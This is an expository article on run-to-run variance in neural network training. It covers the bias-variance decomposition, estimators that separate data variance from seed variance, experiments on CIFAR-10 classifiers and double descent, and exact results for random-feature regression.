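# Run-to-run variance of neural networks trained on different subsets of the data

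## What changes when a network is trained again on different data

Run-to-run variance is how much a neural network's predictions change from one training run to the next. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them until the function reproduces the known answers in a set of examples, the training set. Repeating the process seldom gives the same function. The training set is only a sample, and a second sample would contain different examples. The computer also picks the initial weights and the order of the examples at random, and many training procedures switch off random parts of the network at each step (dropout). A single number, the seed, determines all of these random choices.

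Lowering a neural network's bias does not always raise its variance. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, applied to networks a long-standing statistical analysis of how an estimate depends on its sample, and concluded that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". On this view, a network flexible enough to fit almost any pattern will also fit the accidents of its particular training set. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, later found that bias and variance could both fall as networks were made wider, with more units per layer.

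### Prediction variance

The training procedure is the fixed recipe of architecture, optimiser and number of steps. Neal and colleagues treat it as a function of a training set $S$ of $m$ examples, drawn independently from one distribution, and the randomness of the optimisation, represented here by the seed $R$. Together, $S$ and $R$ determine the trained network. Its output on an input $x$ is $f(x; S, R)$, which may be a single number or a list, such as ten class probabilities.

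If $S$ and $R$ are random, the output at $x$ is random too, and it has a mean over all possible runs, $\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S,R}[f(x;S,R)]$. The prediction variance at $x$ is the average squared distance from that mean:

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S,R}\,\| f(x;S,R) - \bar f(x) \|^2 .$$

Averaging $V(x)$ over inputs from the same distribution gives one number, $V$, that describes the training procedure at a given training-set size. A single trained network has no prediction variance. $V$ doesn't show how the variance is distributed across inputs. For a network that outputs one probability, $V = 0.01$ could mean a variance of 0.01 on every input, or that 4% of inputs get an output of 0 in half the runs and 1 in the other half (a variance of 0.25), while the outputs for the rest never change.

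A new $S$ here means new inputs and new labels. Some theoretical work keeps the inputs and redraws only the labels, which is called "fixed design". Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, point out that fixed design divides the error into bias and variance differently, so results from the two set-ups are not directly comparable.

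### Variance as a part of the error

Under squared loss, prediction variance is one of three terms that add up to the risk, the expected loss on new examples. Let $y$ be the label of a new example and $\bar y(x) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$ its average value for inputs like $x$. Write the error as

$$y - f = (y - \bar y) + (\bar y - \bar f) + (\bar f - f)$$

and square it. Every cross term averages to zero. The noise $y - \bar y$ in a new label has mean zero and does not depend on the training run, and $\bar f - f$ has mean zero over runs by the definition of $\bar f$. The three squares remain:

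$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|y-f\|^2}_{\text{risk}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|y-\bar y\|^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|\bar y-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|f-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{variance}} .$$

Suppose a network estimates the probability that a photograph shows a cat. The photograph does show a cat, so the target is 1, with no noise. Four equally likely runs give 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.6, so the squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16. The squared distances from the mean are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average to a variance of 0.05. The four squared errors (0.01, 0.09, 0.25 and 0.49) average to 0.21, the sum of the squared bias and the variance.

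Geman and colleagues illustrate bias and variance with two extreme learners. A learner that ignores its data and always returns the same function has no variance, but usually a large bias. A learner that draws a curve through every noisy observation is right on average at the observed points, but its variance there equals the variance of the noise. Averaging the outputs of $K$ runs on $K$ fresh datasets divides the variance by $K$ and does not change the bias, so variance is the part of the error that more runs could remove.

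None of the three terms can be negative, so prediction variance cannot exceed the expected squared error. A procedure with an average squared error of 0.10 has a prediction variance of at most 0.10, whatever its architecture. Low variance does not imply low error, because a learner that ignores its data has zero variance and may be wrong everywhere.

Experimenters usually know a test example's label $y$ but not the average $\bar y(x)$. Yang and colleagues therefore define squared bias as the distance from the mean output to the label, so their bias term includes the noise. They compute it by subtracting the variance from the risk. This definition does not change the variance term.

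The identity depends on the squared loss. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, note that classification has analogous ideas but no single three-term identity. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, Yang and colleagues use a generalised version. It replaces the mean output with a normalised geometric mean of the predicted probabilities, and squared distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They could not find an unbiased estimator for the variance in this version, and their estimate was too low when they had few runs.

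### Why two runs are enough for an estimate

Nobody can train a network on every possible dataset, but two runs already carry the necessary information. Take two independent runs, each with its own dataset and its own seed, and call their outputs $f_1$ and $f_2$. Subtracting and adding the common mean gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|f_1 - f_2\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|f_1 - \bar f\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|f_2 - \bar f\|^2 = 2V(x),$$

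because independence removes the cross term. Half the squared difference between two independent runs is therefore an unbiased estimate of the prediction variance. The estimate needs no labels. Combined with the bound above, the identity also limits disagreement: if the procedure's average squared error is 0.10, two independent runs differ by at most 0.20 in expected squared distance.

With $N$ runs, the variance estimator sums the squared distances from the observed mean and divides by $N-1$. Dividing by $N$ underestimates the variance on average, because the observed mean is closer to the runs than the true mean is. With two runs, the average estimate is half the true variance. In *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, Kohavi and Wolpert found a related problem in classification, where naive estimates of the terms of the decomposition from observed frequencies are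 biased, and they derived a correction.

The estimate from two runs is unbiased, but it can be far off at a single input. In the cat example, runs with outputs 0.9 and 0.3 give an estimate of 0.18, and runs with 0.7 and 0.5 give 0.02. The method is usable only because researchers average over thousands of test inputs. Yang and colleagues checked their estimate by splitting their data into two parts and repeating the whole measurement on each. The two variance estimates differed by 3% on average across network widths.

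### Separating the data from the seed

Two independent runs differ in both dataset and seed, so their difference mixes the two causes. The law of total variance, a standard identity of probability theory, separates them:

$$V(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{Var}_R(f \mid S)\big]}_{\text{seed variance}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_S\big(\mathbb{E}_R[f \mid S]\big)}_{\text{data variance}} .$$

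Seed variance is the spread between seeds on one training set, averaged over training sets. Data variance is the spread between training sets after averaging over all possible seeds on each. If the effect of a dataset depends on the seed, these definitions count that interaction as seed variance, though other conventions are possible.

Suppose that in the cat example, dataset A gave 0.9 and 0.7 under two seeds and dataset B gave 0.5 and 0.3. Within each dataset, both outputs are 0.1 from their mean, so the seed variance is 0.01. The dataset means are 0.8 and 0.4, each 0.2 from the overall mean of 0.6, so the data variance is 0.04. The total variance is the sum, 0.05, and four fifths of it comes from the data.

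That calculation treats the two datasets and two seeds as the only ones. If the four runs are instead a sample from many possible datasets, with a different seed for each run, the estimates change. Half the squared difference between the two runs on each dataset is 0.02, which estimates the seed variance. Half the squared difference between the dataset means is 0.08, but this includes half of the seed variance because each mean averages two seeds. Subtracting that 0.01 leaves 0.07 as the estimate of the data variance. The total is now 0.09, which is also the average of half the squared difference over the four pairings of an A run with a B run. The correction matters most when each dataset gets few seeds.

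Neal and colleagues estimated seed variance and data variance in fully connected networks with one hidden layer. At each width, they trained 100 networks, using ten datasets and ten seeds for each dataset. Once the networks were wide enough to fit their training data easily, seed variance fell towards zero as width increased, while data variance rose slowly and levelled off. In very wide networks, most of the remaining variance came from the data, so retraining only with new seeds would have missed it.

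Terms in this area can be misleading. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a study of language-model training, the "data seed" sets the order in which the model trains on a fixed body of text. A different data seed doesn't change the training set, so the resulting spread is seed variance in the sense used here.

### Imitating a fresh dataset

Data variance is defined over fresh datasets, but most researchers have only one dataset and must make several training sets from it. They can split it into parts that share no examples (a disjoint split), draw random subsets that may overlap, or draw bootstrap samples, which are sampled with replacement and have the same size as the original dataset. These methods measure different things. The difference is easiest to see by replacing the network with a learner that outputs the average of its training examples, because that learner's variance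 is known exactly.

Suppose each run computes the average of its training examples, each example has variance 1, and the pool contains 100 examples. The average of $m$ independent examples has variance $1/m$, which is 0.02 for training sets of 50 and 0.01 for training sets of 100. Two random halves of the pool share 25 examples on average, so their averages are more alike than averages of fresh examples would be. *Inference for the Generalization Error*, by Nadeau and Bengio, gives the general rule that if every run has variance $\delta$ and every pair of runs has covariance $\gamma$, the expected sample variance is $\delta - \gamma$. Here $\delta$ is 0.02, and $\gamma$ is 0.01, the variance of the pool's average, because the averages of the halves all scatter around it. The expected sample variance across halves is therefore 0.01, half the true variance for training sets of 50.

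Disjoint halves have no examples in common, their covariance is zero, and they show the full 0.02.

| Source of the training sets | Examples in each | Expected variance between runs | True variance at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Disjoint halves of the pool | 50 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| Random halves of the pool | 50 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |
| Random subsets of 90 | 90 | 0.0011 | 0.0111 |
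| Bootstrap samples | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |

Random subsets that hold 90% of the pool show only a tenth of the variance across independent datasets of that size. Random halves give 0.01, the true variance for all 100 examples, because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the sample size. A network's variance may not follow this rule. The bootstrap's good result may not carry over to networks either. A bootstrap sample of 100 contains about 63 distinct examples, and the rest are repeats. The repeats add the right amount of variance to an average, but a network that can already memorise its training set may learn little from a second copy, and would then in effect be training on a smaller dataset. Neal and colleagues used 50 bootstrap samples to measure total variance.

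Yang and colleagues chose disjoint splits, mostly two halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Splitting the data into more parts leaves fewer examples in each. To make their estimate of the variance less noisy, they repeated the random split three times, training six networks in all, and averaged the results. The estimate is still unbiased for training sets of 25,000, but they did not measure the variance at 50,000.

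The variance of a network's test score at half the training-set size is not always an upper limit for its variance at full size. Nadeau and Bengio conjecture that such a limit holds for the variance of an error estimate, and build a deliberately cautious statistical test on that assumption. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small regression networks on 50 random training sets at each of nine sizes. For some methods, the variance of the test score peaked at an intermediate size, which was 500 examples on one robotics dataset.

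Ignoring the overlap between random splits makes tests that compare learning algorithms less reliable. Nadeau and Bengio simulated such comparisons on samples of 300 examples, using tests that should reject a true hypothesis 10% of the time. The common test, which treats scores from these splits as independent, rejected true hypotheses far more often.

### Predictions, scores and sampled answers

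Prediction variance differs from the variance of a score such as accuracy. If two classifiers each mislabel a different 10 of the same 100 photographs, both are 90% accurate, but they disagree on 20 photographs, a class-flip rate of 20%. Changes on individual inputs can cancel when a score averages over many inputs, so stable accuracy is weak evidence of stable predictions.

A score also depends on the examples in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that seeds with high scores on one set of test data did no better than average on another, so choosing the run with the best test score may not yield a better network. Many papers compute error bars by resampling the test items while holding the trained models fixed, which leaves out the variance between training runs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*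 (2026), which compares separately trained language models, notes this limitation in its own intervals and adds a term for the variance between seeds.

Some models add another kind of randomness after training. A language model that samples its words, an image generator, and a game-playing agent that picks actions at random can all give different results from one run to the next with the same weights. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in small grid worlds, trained each of its two architectures under 30 seeds and ran every trained agent repeatedly on the same maps. It then estimated separate variances for the training seed, the map, the combination of seed and map, and repeated attempts by the same weights on the same map. Zhan and colleagues similarly use the law of total variance to divide the variance of a score into evaluation noise for a fixed trained model and variation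 between training runs.

How much of the variance comes from retraining and how much from evaluation determines which step is worth repeating. *The FID Lottery* (2026) measured both for an image generator, using the Fréchet inception distance, a score that compares generated images with real ones. The score had a standard deviation of 0.438 across training seeds and 0.137 across batches of images sampled from one trained generator, so retraining contributed about ten times as much variance as resampling. Scoring more batches from a single generator would average out the sampling variation but not the variation between training seeds.

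## Image classifiers trained on separate halves of CIFAR-10

In 1992 Geman and colleagues ran two sets of experiments to show that larger networks have a larger prediction variance. In one task, each input was a point in a rectangle, and its label depended on whether it lay above or below a wavy line. The data was artificial, so they could generate as much as they needed. They trained networks with one hidden layer of one to 15 units, using 100 independent training sets of 100 points for each size, and computed the mean output and the spread around it. Without noise, the 15-unit network had the lowest error. In a noisy version, where points near the line could carry either label, variance grew with the number of units and the single-unit network did best.

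The other task used 1,200 digits handwritten by 12 people, as 16-by-16 images of black or white pixels. To make the task harder, Geman and colleagues flipped each pixel with a probability of 20%. They kept 600 digits for testing and drew training sets of 200 from the rest. They used 50 training sets for most network sizes but ten for the largest, which had 24 hidden units. They concluded that "bias falls and variance increases with the number of hidden units", although the variance of their largest networks dipped. They blamed the dip on convergence problems and on stopping training early.

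Early stopping complicates the comparison between network sizes. In a four-unit network, bias fell and variance rose throughout training, and the total error was lowest after about 100 steps. Geman and colleagues therefore chose the number of steps that minimised the total error for each size, so their networks differ in training length as well as in size. The training sets also overlapped, which probably made the measured variance too small. Two sets of 200 from the same 600 digits share about 67 on average.

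*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) re-examines the original graphs and finds that they do not support the claim about hidden units. In the digit experiment, variance falls over roughly the last two thirds of the size range. In the noise-free point task, it already falls between 7 and 15 hidden units.

### Networks with up to 10,000 hidden units

By then, Neal and colleagues had measured bias and variance on five tasks: MNIST (digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10, a 100-example subset of MNIST, and a noisy sine wave with 80 training points. The networks again had one hidden layer, with 5 to 10,000 units on the sine wave. They left out dropout, data augmentation and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and generally kept training long after the networks fitted every training example. Bias and total variance both fell as width increased on all five tasks, and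 the fall in total variance came from the seed variance.

The result on the 100-example subset of MNIST depended on how Neal and colleagues chose the step size, which sets how far each update moves the weights. They tuned it separately for each width. When they instead used a step size of 0.01 for every network, the variance curve became U-shaped, and bias no longer fell steadily. They attribute this to one step size suiting some widths and not others. A curve of variance against width therefore also depends on which other settings the experimenter holds fixed.

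Linear regression gives a reason why variance need not keep growing. Suppose a model has $N$ weights and $m$ training examples with fixed inputs, and the noise in the labels has variance $\sigma^2$. Neal and colleagues show that the variance, averaged over the training inputs, is

$$\frac{N}{m}\sigma^2 \ \text{ for } N \le m, \qquad \frac{r}{m}\sigma^2 \ \text{ for } N > m,$$

where $r$ is the number of independent directions among the training inputs. Since $r$ cannot exceed $m$, the variance stops growing once there are more weights than examples. In that regime, gradient descent never changes the weights in directions that no training input touches, so those weights keep their random initial values. At a new input $x$, they add a seed variance of $\|P_\perp x\|^2/N$, where $P_\perp x$ is the part of $x$ that lies in the untouched directions. For inputs of a given length, this shrinks as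 $N$ grows.

Averaging over the training inputs hides the variance at new inputs, which can be very large when $N$ is close to $m$. To extend the argument to neural networks, Neal and colleagues also had to assume that learning takes place in a small set of directions whose number does not depend on the width, and they call their assumptions strong.

### Six networks at every width

Yang and colleagues measured the variance of ResNet34 image classifiers with widths $w$ from 2 to 64. ResNet34 is a convolutional network with 34 layers and shortcut connections that skip some of them. The width sets the number of filters, which are small pattern detectors that scan the image. The first group of layers has $w$ filters per layer, and the next three have $2w$, $4w$ and $8w$. The standard network for CIFAR-10 has a width of 16.

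At each width, Yang and colleagues trained one network on each of two disjoint halves of the 50,000 training photographs, for 500 passes over the data with weight decay. The loss was the squared distance between the output probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the right class, 0 for the other nine) instead of the usual cross-entropy, so that it matched the decomposition. The variance estimate $\hat V(x)$ at a test image $x$ is half the squared difference between the two networks' outputs. They averaged it over the test images and over three random splits, which took six networks per width. The three splits reuse the same photographs, so they carry less information than three fresh datasets would, but their average is still at least as precise as the estimate from a single split.

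Squared bias fell steadily as the networks widened. Variance rose to a peak and then fell, a shape that Yang and colleagues call unimodal, or bell-shaped. The paper shows the curve in a graph but doesn't give the peak's height or width in numbers. The variance axis runs from 0.045 to 0.085, so the peak is near 0.085, a little under twice the lowest value. Squared bias was larger than variance and fell faster than variance rose, so the risk fell with each increase in width, and a graph of test error alone would not have shown the peak.

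If every network put a probability of 1 on a single class, a variance of 0.085 would mean that two networks disagree on 8.5% of the test images. Two such outputs are at a squared distance of 2 if the predicted labels differ and 0 if they agree, so $\hat V(x)$ is either 1 or 0, and its average is the class-flip rate. Real networks spread their probabilities over several classes, so the correspondence is rough. Neal and colleagues relate squared error to accuracy more rigorously. A misclassified image has a probability below one half on its true class, so its squared error is above one quarter, and the share of misclassified images is at most four times the mean squared error.

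Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller training sets, splitting the data into 5 or 20 parts instead of two. The ranges below come from the scales of their graphs, so they are approximate.

| Training examples per network | Networks per width | Variance across widths |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 6 | 0.045 to 0.085 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.07 to 0.12 |
| 2,500 | 20 | 0.14 to 0.20 |

Training on ten times as much data reduced the variance by a factor of two to about three, whereas the variance of a simple average would have fallen tenfold.

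Yang and colleagues found the bell shape in every setting they tried, including two other convolutional architectures (ResNeXt29 and VGG11), the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, and networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. They also found it when they replaced squared distance with a decomposition for right-or-wrong error.

They regard the fall in variance after the peak as the main unexplained part of their results, and conjecture that regularisation, a preference for small or simple solutions, lowers variance in wide networks. Stronger weight decay did lower variance in their experiments, but Neal and colleagues also found lower variance in wider networks without using weight decay, so an explicit penalty cannot be the whole explanation. Gradient descent may have a similar effect without a penalty. In the linear model with more weights than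 examples, it converges to the solution closest to the starting weights.

### Variance under cross-entropy loss

Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the correct class. Averaging probabilities in the ordinary way does not split this loss neatly into bias and variance, but averaging their logarithms does. Let $\pi[l]$ be the probability that one run gives to class $l$. The central prediction is the normalised geometric mean over runs,

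$$\bar\pi[l] = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(\mathbb{E}\log\pi[l]\big), \qquad Z = \sum_l \exp\big(\mathbb{E}\log\pi[l]\big),$$

where dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the definition for the correct class $c$ gives the expected loss:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\log\pi[c] = \underbrace{-\log\bar\pi[c]}_{\text{bias}} \; \underbrace{-\log Z}_{\text{variance}} .$$

The bias term is the loss of the central prediction $\bar\pi$. The variance term equals the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $\bar\pi$ to the individual runs, $\mathbb{E}\sum_l \bar\pi[l]\log(\bar\pi[l]/\pi[l])$, because the average of $\log(\bar\pi[l]/\pi[l])$ is $-\log Z$ for every class. The variance term is zero when all runs give the same probabilities.

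For example, two equally likely runs might classify a photograph of a cat, with cat and dog as the only classes. One run assigns cat a probability of 0.9 and the other assigns it 0.5. The geometric means are $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.5} = 0.671$ for cat and $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.224$ for dog. Dividing by their sum, $Z = 0.894$, gives the central prediction, 0.75 for cat and 0.25 for dog. The bias is $-\log 0.75 = 0.288$ and the variance is $-\log 0.894 = 0.112$. Their sum, 0.399 when computed from unrounded values, is the average of the two runs' losses, 0.105 and 0.693.

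Yang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into five sets of 10,000 images, trained a network on each, and repeated this with four random splits. For each test image, they averaged the log-probabilities predicted by the 20 networks, then exponentiated and normalised the result. The variance was the mean KL divergence from this averaged distribution to the 20 outputs, and the bias was again the risk minus the variance.

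The estimate is too low on average because it replaces the true mean $\mathbb{E}\log\pi[l]$ with an average over a few networks. The variance, $-\log\sum_l\exp(\cdot)$, is a concave function of these means, so random error in them lowers its expected value. With a single network, $Z$ is exactly 1 and the estimated variance is zero, however much the runs differ. Under squared loss, the shortfall is a fixed fraction of the true variance for a given $N$, and dividing by $N-1$ instead of $N$ removes it. For the KL version, the shortfall depends on how the outputs are distributed, so no fixed factor can correct it. When Yang and colleagues went from one split to four, the variance curve rose and the bias curve fell, as expected, and both kept their shapes.

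Variance again followed a bell-shaped curve as the networks widened, and this time it was about as large as the bias, so the test loss also rose and then fell.

### Double descent

Double descent is a pattern in which test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak, and then falls again. The peak lies near the size at which the model first fits its training set exactly. Neal credits the term to Belkin and colleagues, who found the pattern in neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees). Other researchers had described it earlier, in linear networks and on MNIST. In modern image classifiers, the peak often appears only when experimenters add wrong labels to the training data.

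Yang and colleagues explain this with the squared bias and variance curves they measured. The risk is the sum of the two, and squared bias always falls with width, so the risk can rise only where variance rises faster than squared bias falls. Suppose that widening a network lowers the squared bias by 0.03 and raises the variance by 0.02. The risk falls by 0.01, so the test error alone doesn't reveal the rise in variance. If wrong labels make the variance rise by 0.05 instead, the risk rises by 0.02. Beyond the variance peak, both terms fall, and so does the risk.

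To test this, they trained ResNet34 on sets of 10,000 photographs in which they had replaced some labels with random classes. Their code repository, *Rethink BiasVariance Tradeoff*, specifies the label noise as a number of examples, such as 1,000 in each set of 10,000 for the 10% level. Each training set has its own wrong labels, so networks that memorise them learn different mistakes. Variance rose at noise levels of 10% and 20%, and the risk curve showed double descent. With clean labels, the same architecture had a peak in variance but not in risk. The experiment used only one split of the data into five training sets for each noise level, so the results can't be compared across splits.

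### Deeper networks and corrupted photographs

Yang and colleagues compared ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, all built from the same type of block so that only the depth changed. Deeper networks had lower bias and higher variance. The differences in variance were around 0.01, small compared with the changes in bias, so the deeper networks usually had lower risk. At large widths, however, the 50-layer network had slightly more bias than the others, which Yang and colleagues attribute to difficulties in training it with this simpler type of block. Experiments with a second type of block and with VGG networks showed the same trend.

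Neal and colleagues also studied the effect of depth. Plain fully connected networks became hard to train beyond about 20 layers, which confounded the comparison, so they used an initialisation that keeps signals from growing or shrinking as they pass through the layers. With this initialisation, bias fell and variance rose slowly as depth increased, and test error increased by only about 0.1% between 25 and 200 layers.

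Yang and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, random noise and weather effects. Both bias and variance rose, and most of the extra error came from bias. In the paper's graphs, variance across the three depths ranges from about 0.03 to 0.09 on ordinary photographs and from about 0.08 to 0.18 on corrupted ones. Two networks that mostly agree on clean photographs can therefore disagree considerably more on corrupted ones. The deeper networks again had lower bias and higher variance, and they made fewer errors on the corrupted images.

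### How far the design can be trusted

The trend across training-set sizes suggests that networks trained on all 50,000 photographs would have lower variance, but it does not show at what width the variance would peak. If the peak depends on the width at which a network can just fit its training set, it should move towards wider networks as the set grows. In a simplified linear network that Yang and colleagues analysed, with far more examples than input dimensions, the peak's position depends on the number of input dimensions instead.

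The small number of networks is less of a problem for the main result. When Yang and colleagues compared variance estimates from two separate portions of the data, the estimates differed by about 3%, whereas the variance at the peak is nearly twice the lowest value. Even the differences of 0.01 between depths are well above 3% of the variances involved. But the check covered only ResNet18 under squared loss, so it gives less assurance about the cross-entropy results.

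A more serious limitation is that the method cannot separate data variance from seed variance. The formulas in the paper treat the training set as the only source of randomness, but two networks normally start from different weights too. Either source could produce the whole bell-shaped variance curve, or one could produce its rising side and the other its falling side. Training two seeds on each half would have made it possible to estimate both variances, but would have required 12 networks per width instead of six. In the networks that Neal and colleagues trained, seed variance was the part that shrank with width, which suggests that the falling side is mostly seed variance. Those networks had a single hidden layer, though, and the result may not carry over to a ResNet.

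The later paper *Understanding Double Descent Requires A Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* argues that the total variance does not show how much each source of randomness contributes to it, and that this has been a main obstacle to explaining why very large networks have both low bias and low variance.

In *On Bias-Variance Alignment in Deep Models*, Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) measured bias and variance on individual images instead of averaging over the test set. Across a range of architectures and datasets, they found that squared bias and variance are approximately equal on each correctly classified example. Among these examples, the runs therefore differ more where their average prediction is further from the truth. Chen and colleagues derive this alignment from the assumption that the models are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of predictions made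 with 80% confidence are correct. They also derive an approximate version from neural collapse, the tendency of a network's internal representations of each class to cluster around a single point late in training. Where squared bias equals the variance $V(x)$, the expected squared error is $2V(x)$, which is also the expected squared difference between two independent runs.

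## Random-feature regression, where the variance can be calculated

A random-feature model is a network with one hidden layer in which training changes only the output layer. The first-layer weights keep the values set by the seed. The model is simple enough for theorists to calculate how much of its variance comes from the data and how much from the seed. Yang and colleagues could not separate these two sources in their ResNets.

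The hidden layer has $w$ units. Unit $i$ has a random weight vector $\theta_i$ and computes $z_i(x) = \sigma(\theta_i \cdot x/\sqrt d)$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the weighted sum $f(x) = \sum_i a_i z_i(x)$. Ridge regression chooses the weights $a_i$ that minimise the squared error on the $m$ training examples plus a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. If $Z$ is the matrix of unit values, with one row per training example and one column per unit, and $y$ is the list of labels, the solution is

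$$a = (Z^\top Z + \lambda I)^{-1} Z^\top y .$$

The formula replaces the training process, so there is no step size or stopping time to choose. The only random quantities are the training inputs $X$, the errors $\varepsilon$ in their labels, and the seed $R$, which sets the vectors $\theta_i$. The inputs and label errors together make up the training set $S$.

The variance of $f(x)$ is an average over these three sources, and it depends on the eigenvalues of a large random matrix. If $m$, $d$ and $w$ grow together with their ratios fixed, the distribution of the eigenvalues converges, and the variance converges to a number that depends only on the ratios, the penalty, the noise level and the choice of $\sigma$. d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues calculated this limit in *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020) using the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully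 rigorous. Their formulas matched simulations with only 200 input dimensions.

### The interpolation threshold

The interpolation threshold is the size at which a model can first fit every training example exactly. For random features it is $w = m$, because an exact fit means solving $m$ equations with $w$ unknown weights. Below the threshold, the model usually has too few weights for an exact fit. Above it, many exact fits exist, and ridge regression with a vanishing penalty picks the one with the smallest weights. At the threshold there is only one exact fit, and it must reproduce every label error, often by using very large weights.

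Ordinary linear regression has the same problem. With $w$ independent Gaussian inputs and label noise of variance 1, the standard formula for the variance at a new input, averaged over inputs, is

$$\frac{w}{m-w-1} \ \text{ for } w < m-1, \qquad \frac{m}{w-m-1} \ \text{ for } w > m+1 .$$

With 100 examples, the variance is about 1 for 50 input features, 10 for 90, 11 for 110, 1 again for 200 and 0.11 for 1,000. Neal and colleagues' formula has no peak near 100 features, because it gives the variance only at the training inputs.

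### Noise, initialisation and sampling variance

d'Ascoli and colleagues divide the variance of the random-feature model into three terms by averaging out one source at a time:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{X,R}\,\mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon(f)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathrm{Var}_R\big(\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon f\big)}_{\text{initialisation}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_X\big(\mathbb{E}_{R,\varepsilon} f\big)}_{\text{sampling}} .$$

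In the limit of zero penalty, the noise and initialisation terms grow without limit as $w$ approaches $m$ and fall again beyond it. In very wide models the initialisation term shrinks in proportion to $1/w$, while part of the noise term remains. The sampling variance and the squared bias stay finite at $w = m$ and are constant beyond it. A larger penalty smooths out the peak.

The initialisation term diverges at the threshold even if the labels contain no noise. d'Ascoli and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear part of the features, which acts like extra noise because the model cannot use it to represent the target. Near the threshold, the model fits this noise too. Adding more features spreads the noise over more weights, so it averages out.

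They conclude that label noise and initialisation cause double descent. An earlier analysis of the same model found that the bias also diverges, but it computed the bias without averaging over the random features, so its bias term included the initialisation variance.

### Why the order of averaging changes the answer

Suppose two datasets and two seeds, the only ones possible, give these outputs on one input:

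| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dataset B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The total variance is 0.25. With the dataset fixed, the variance within each row is 0.25 and the row means are equal, so this calculation assigns all the variance to the seed. With the seed fixed, the variance within each column is also 0.25 and the column means are equal, so this calculation assigns all the variance to the data. Both calculations use the law of total variance correctly.

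In *Understanding Double Descent Requires A Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Adlam and Pennington remove the ambiguity by giving the shared part its own term:

$$V_S = \mathrm{Var}_S(\mathbb{E}_R f), \qquad V_R = \mathrm{Var}_R(\mathbb{E}_S f), \qquad V_{SR} = V - V_S - V_R .$$

The interaction variance $V_{SR}$ is the part that the data and the seed explain together but neither explains alone. In the table, $V_S$ and $V_R$ are zero and $V_{SR}$ is 0.25. In the cat example, changing the dataset shifted the output by the same amount under both seeds, so the interaction is zero and the order makes no difference. Adlam and Pennington prove that dividing the variance into $V_S$, $V_R$ and $V_{SR}$ is the only division that treats all the sources alike and stays consistent when one of them is averaged out.

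The data variance of earlier sections is $V_S$, and the seed variance is $V_R + V_{SR}$. The seed variance that Neal and colleagues saw shrink with width therefore includes the interaction. An experimenter can estimate the interaction by training four networks, one for each combination of two datasets and two seeds. If $f_{ij}$ is the output for dataset $i$ and seed $j$, then $\frac{1}{4}(f_{11} - f_{12} - f_{21} + f_{22})^2$ is an unbiased estimate of $V_{SR}$, because the separate effects of dataset and seed cancel.

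For random-feature regression with a vanishing penalty, Adlam and Pennington prove that $V_S$ and $V_R$ stay finite at the interpolation threshold and only their interaction diverges. They then separate the dataset's inputs from its label errors, which splits the variance into seven terms. Two of them diverge: the interaction of inputs and seed, and the interaction of inputs, label errors and seed. The first is present even with perfect labels, so the peak does not require label noise. The second is proportional to the variance of the label noise, so noisier labels make the peak higher.

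### The size of each term

*What Causes the Test Error?* (Lin and Dobriban, 2020) reaches the same conclusion using analysis of variance, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors. Its main model is a linear network whose random first layer projects the input onto fewer dimensions, and the paper gives an exact formula for each term. The table applies these formulas to 80 features, 80 examples and 100 input dimensions, proportions that put the model exactly at the threshold. The signal has strength 1 and the label noise has variance 0.09.

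| Term | Penalty 0.01 | Best penalty (0.36) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Seed | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Inputs and label errors | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Inputs and seed | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Inputs, label errors and seed | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Total variance | 1.47 | 0.25 |
| Squared bias | 0.08 | 0.31 |

With the small penalty, the two terms that involve both the inputs and the seed make up 70% of the variance. The order used by d'Ascoli and colleagues gives about 0.9 for initialisation and 0.14 for sampling. Swapping those two sources in the order gives about 0.9 for sampling and 0.13 for initialisation.

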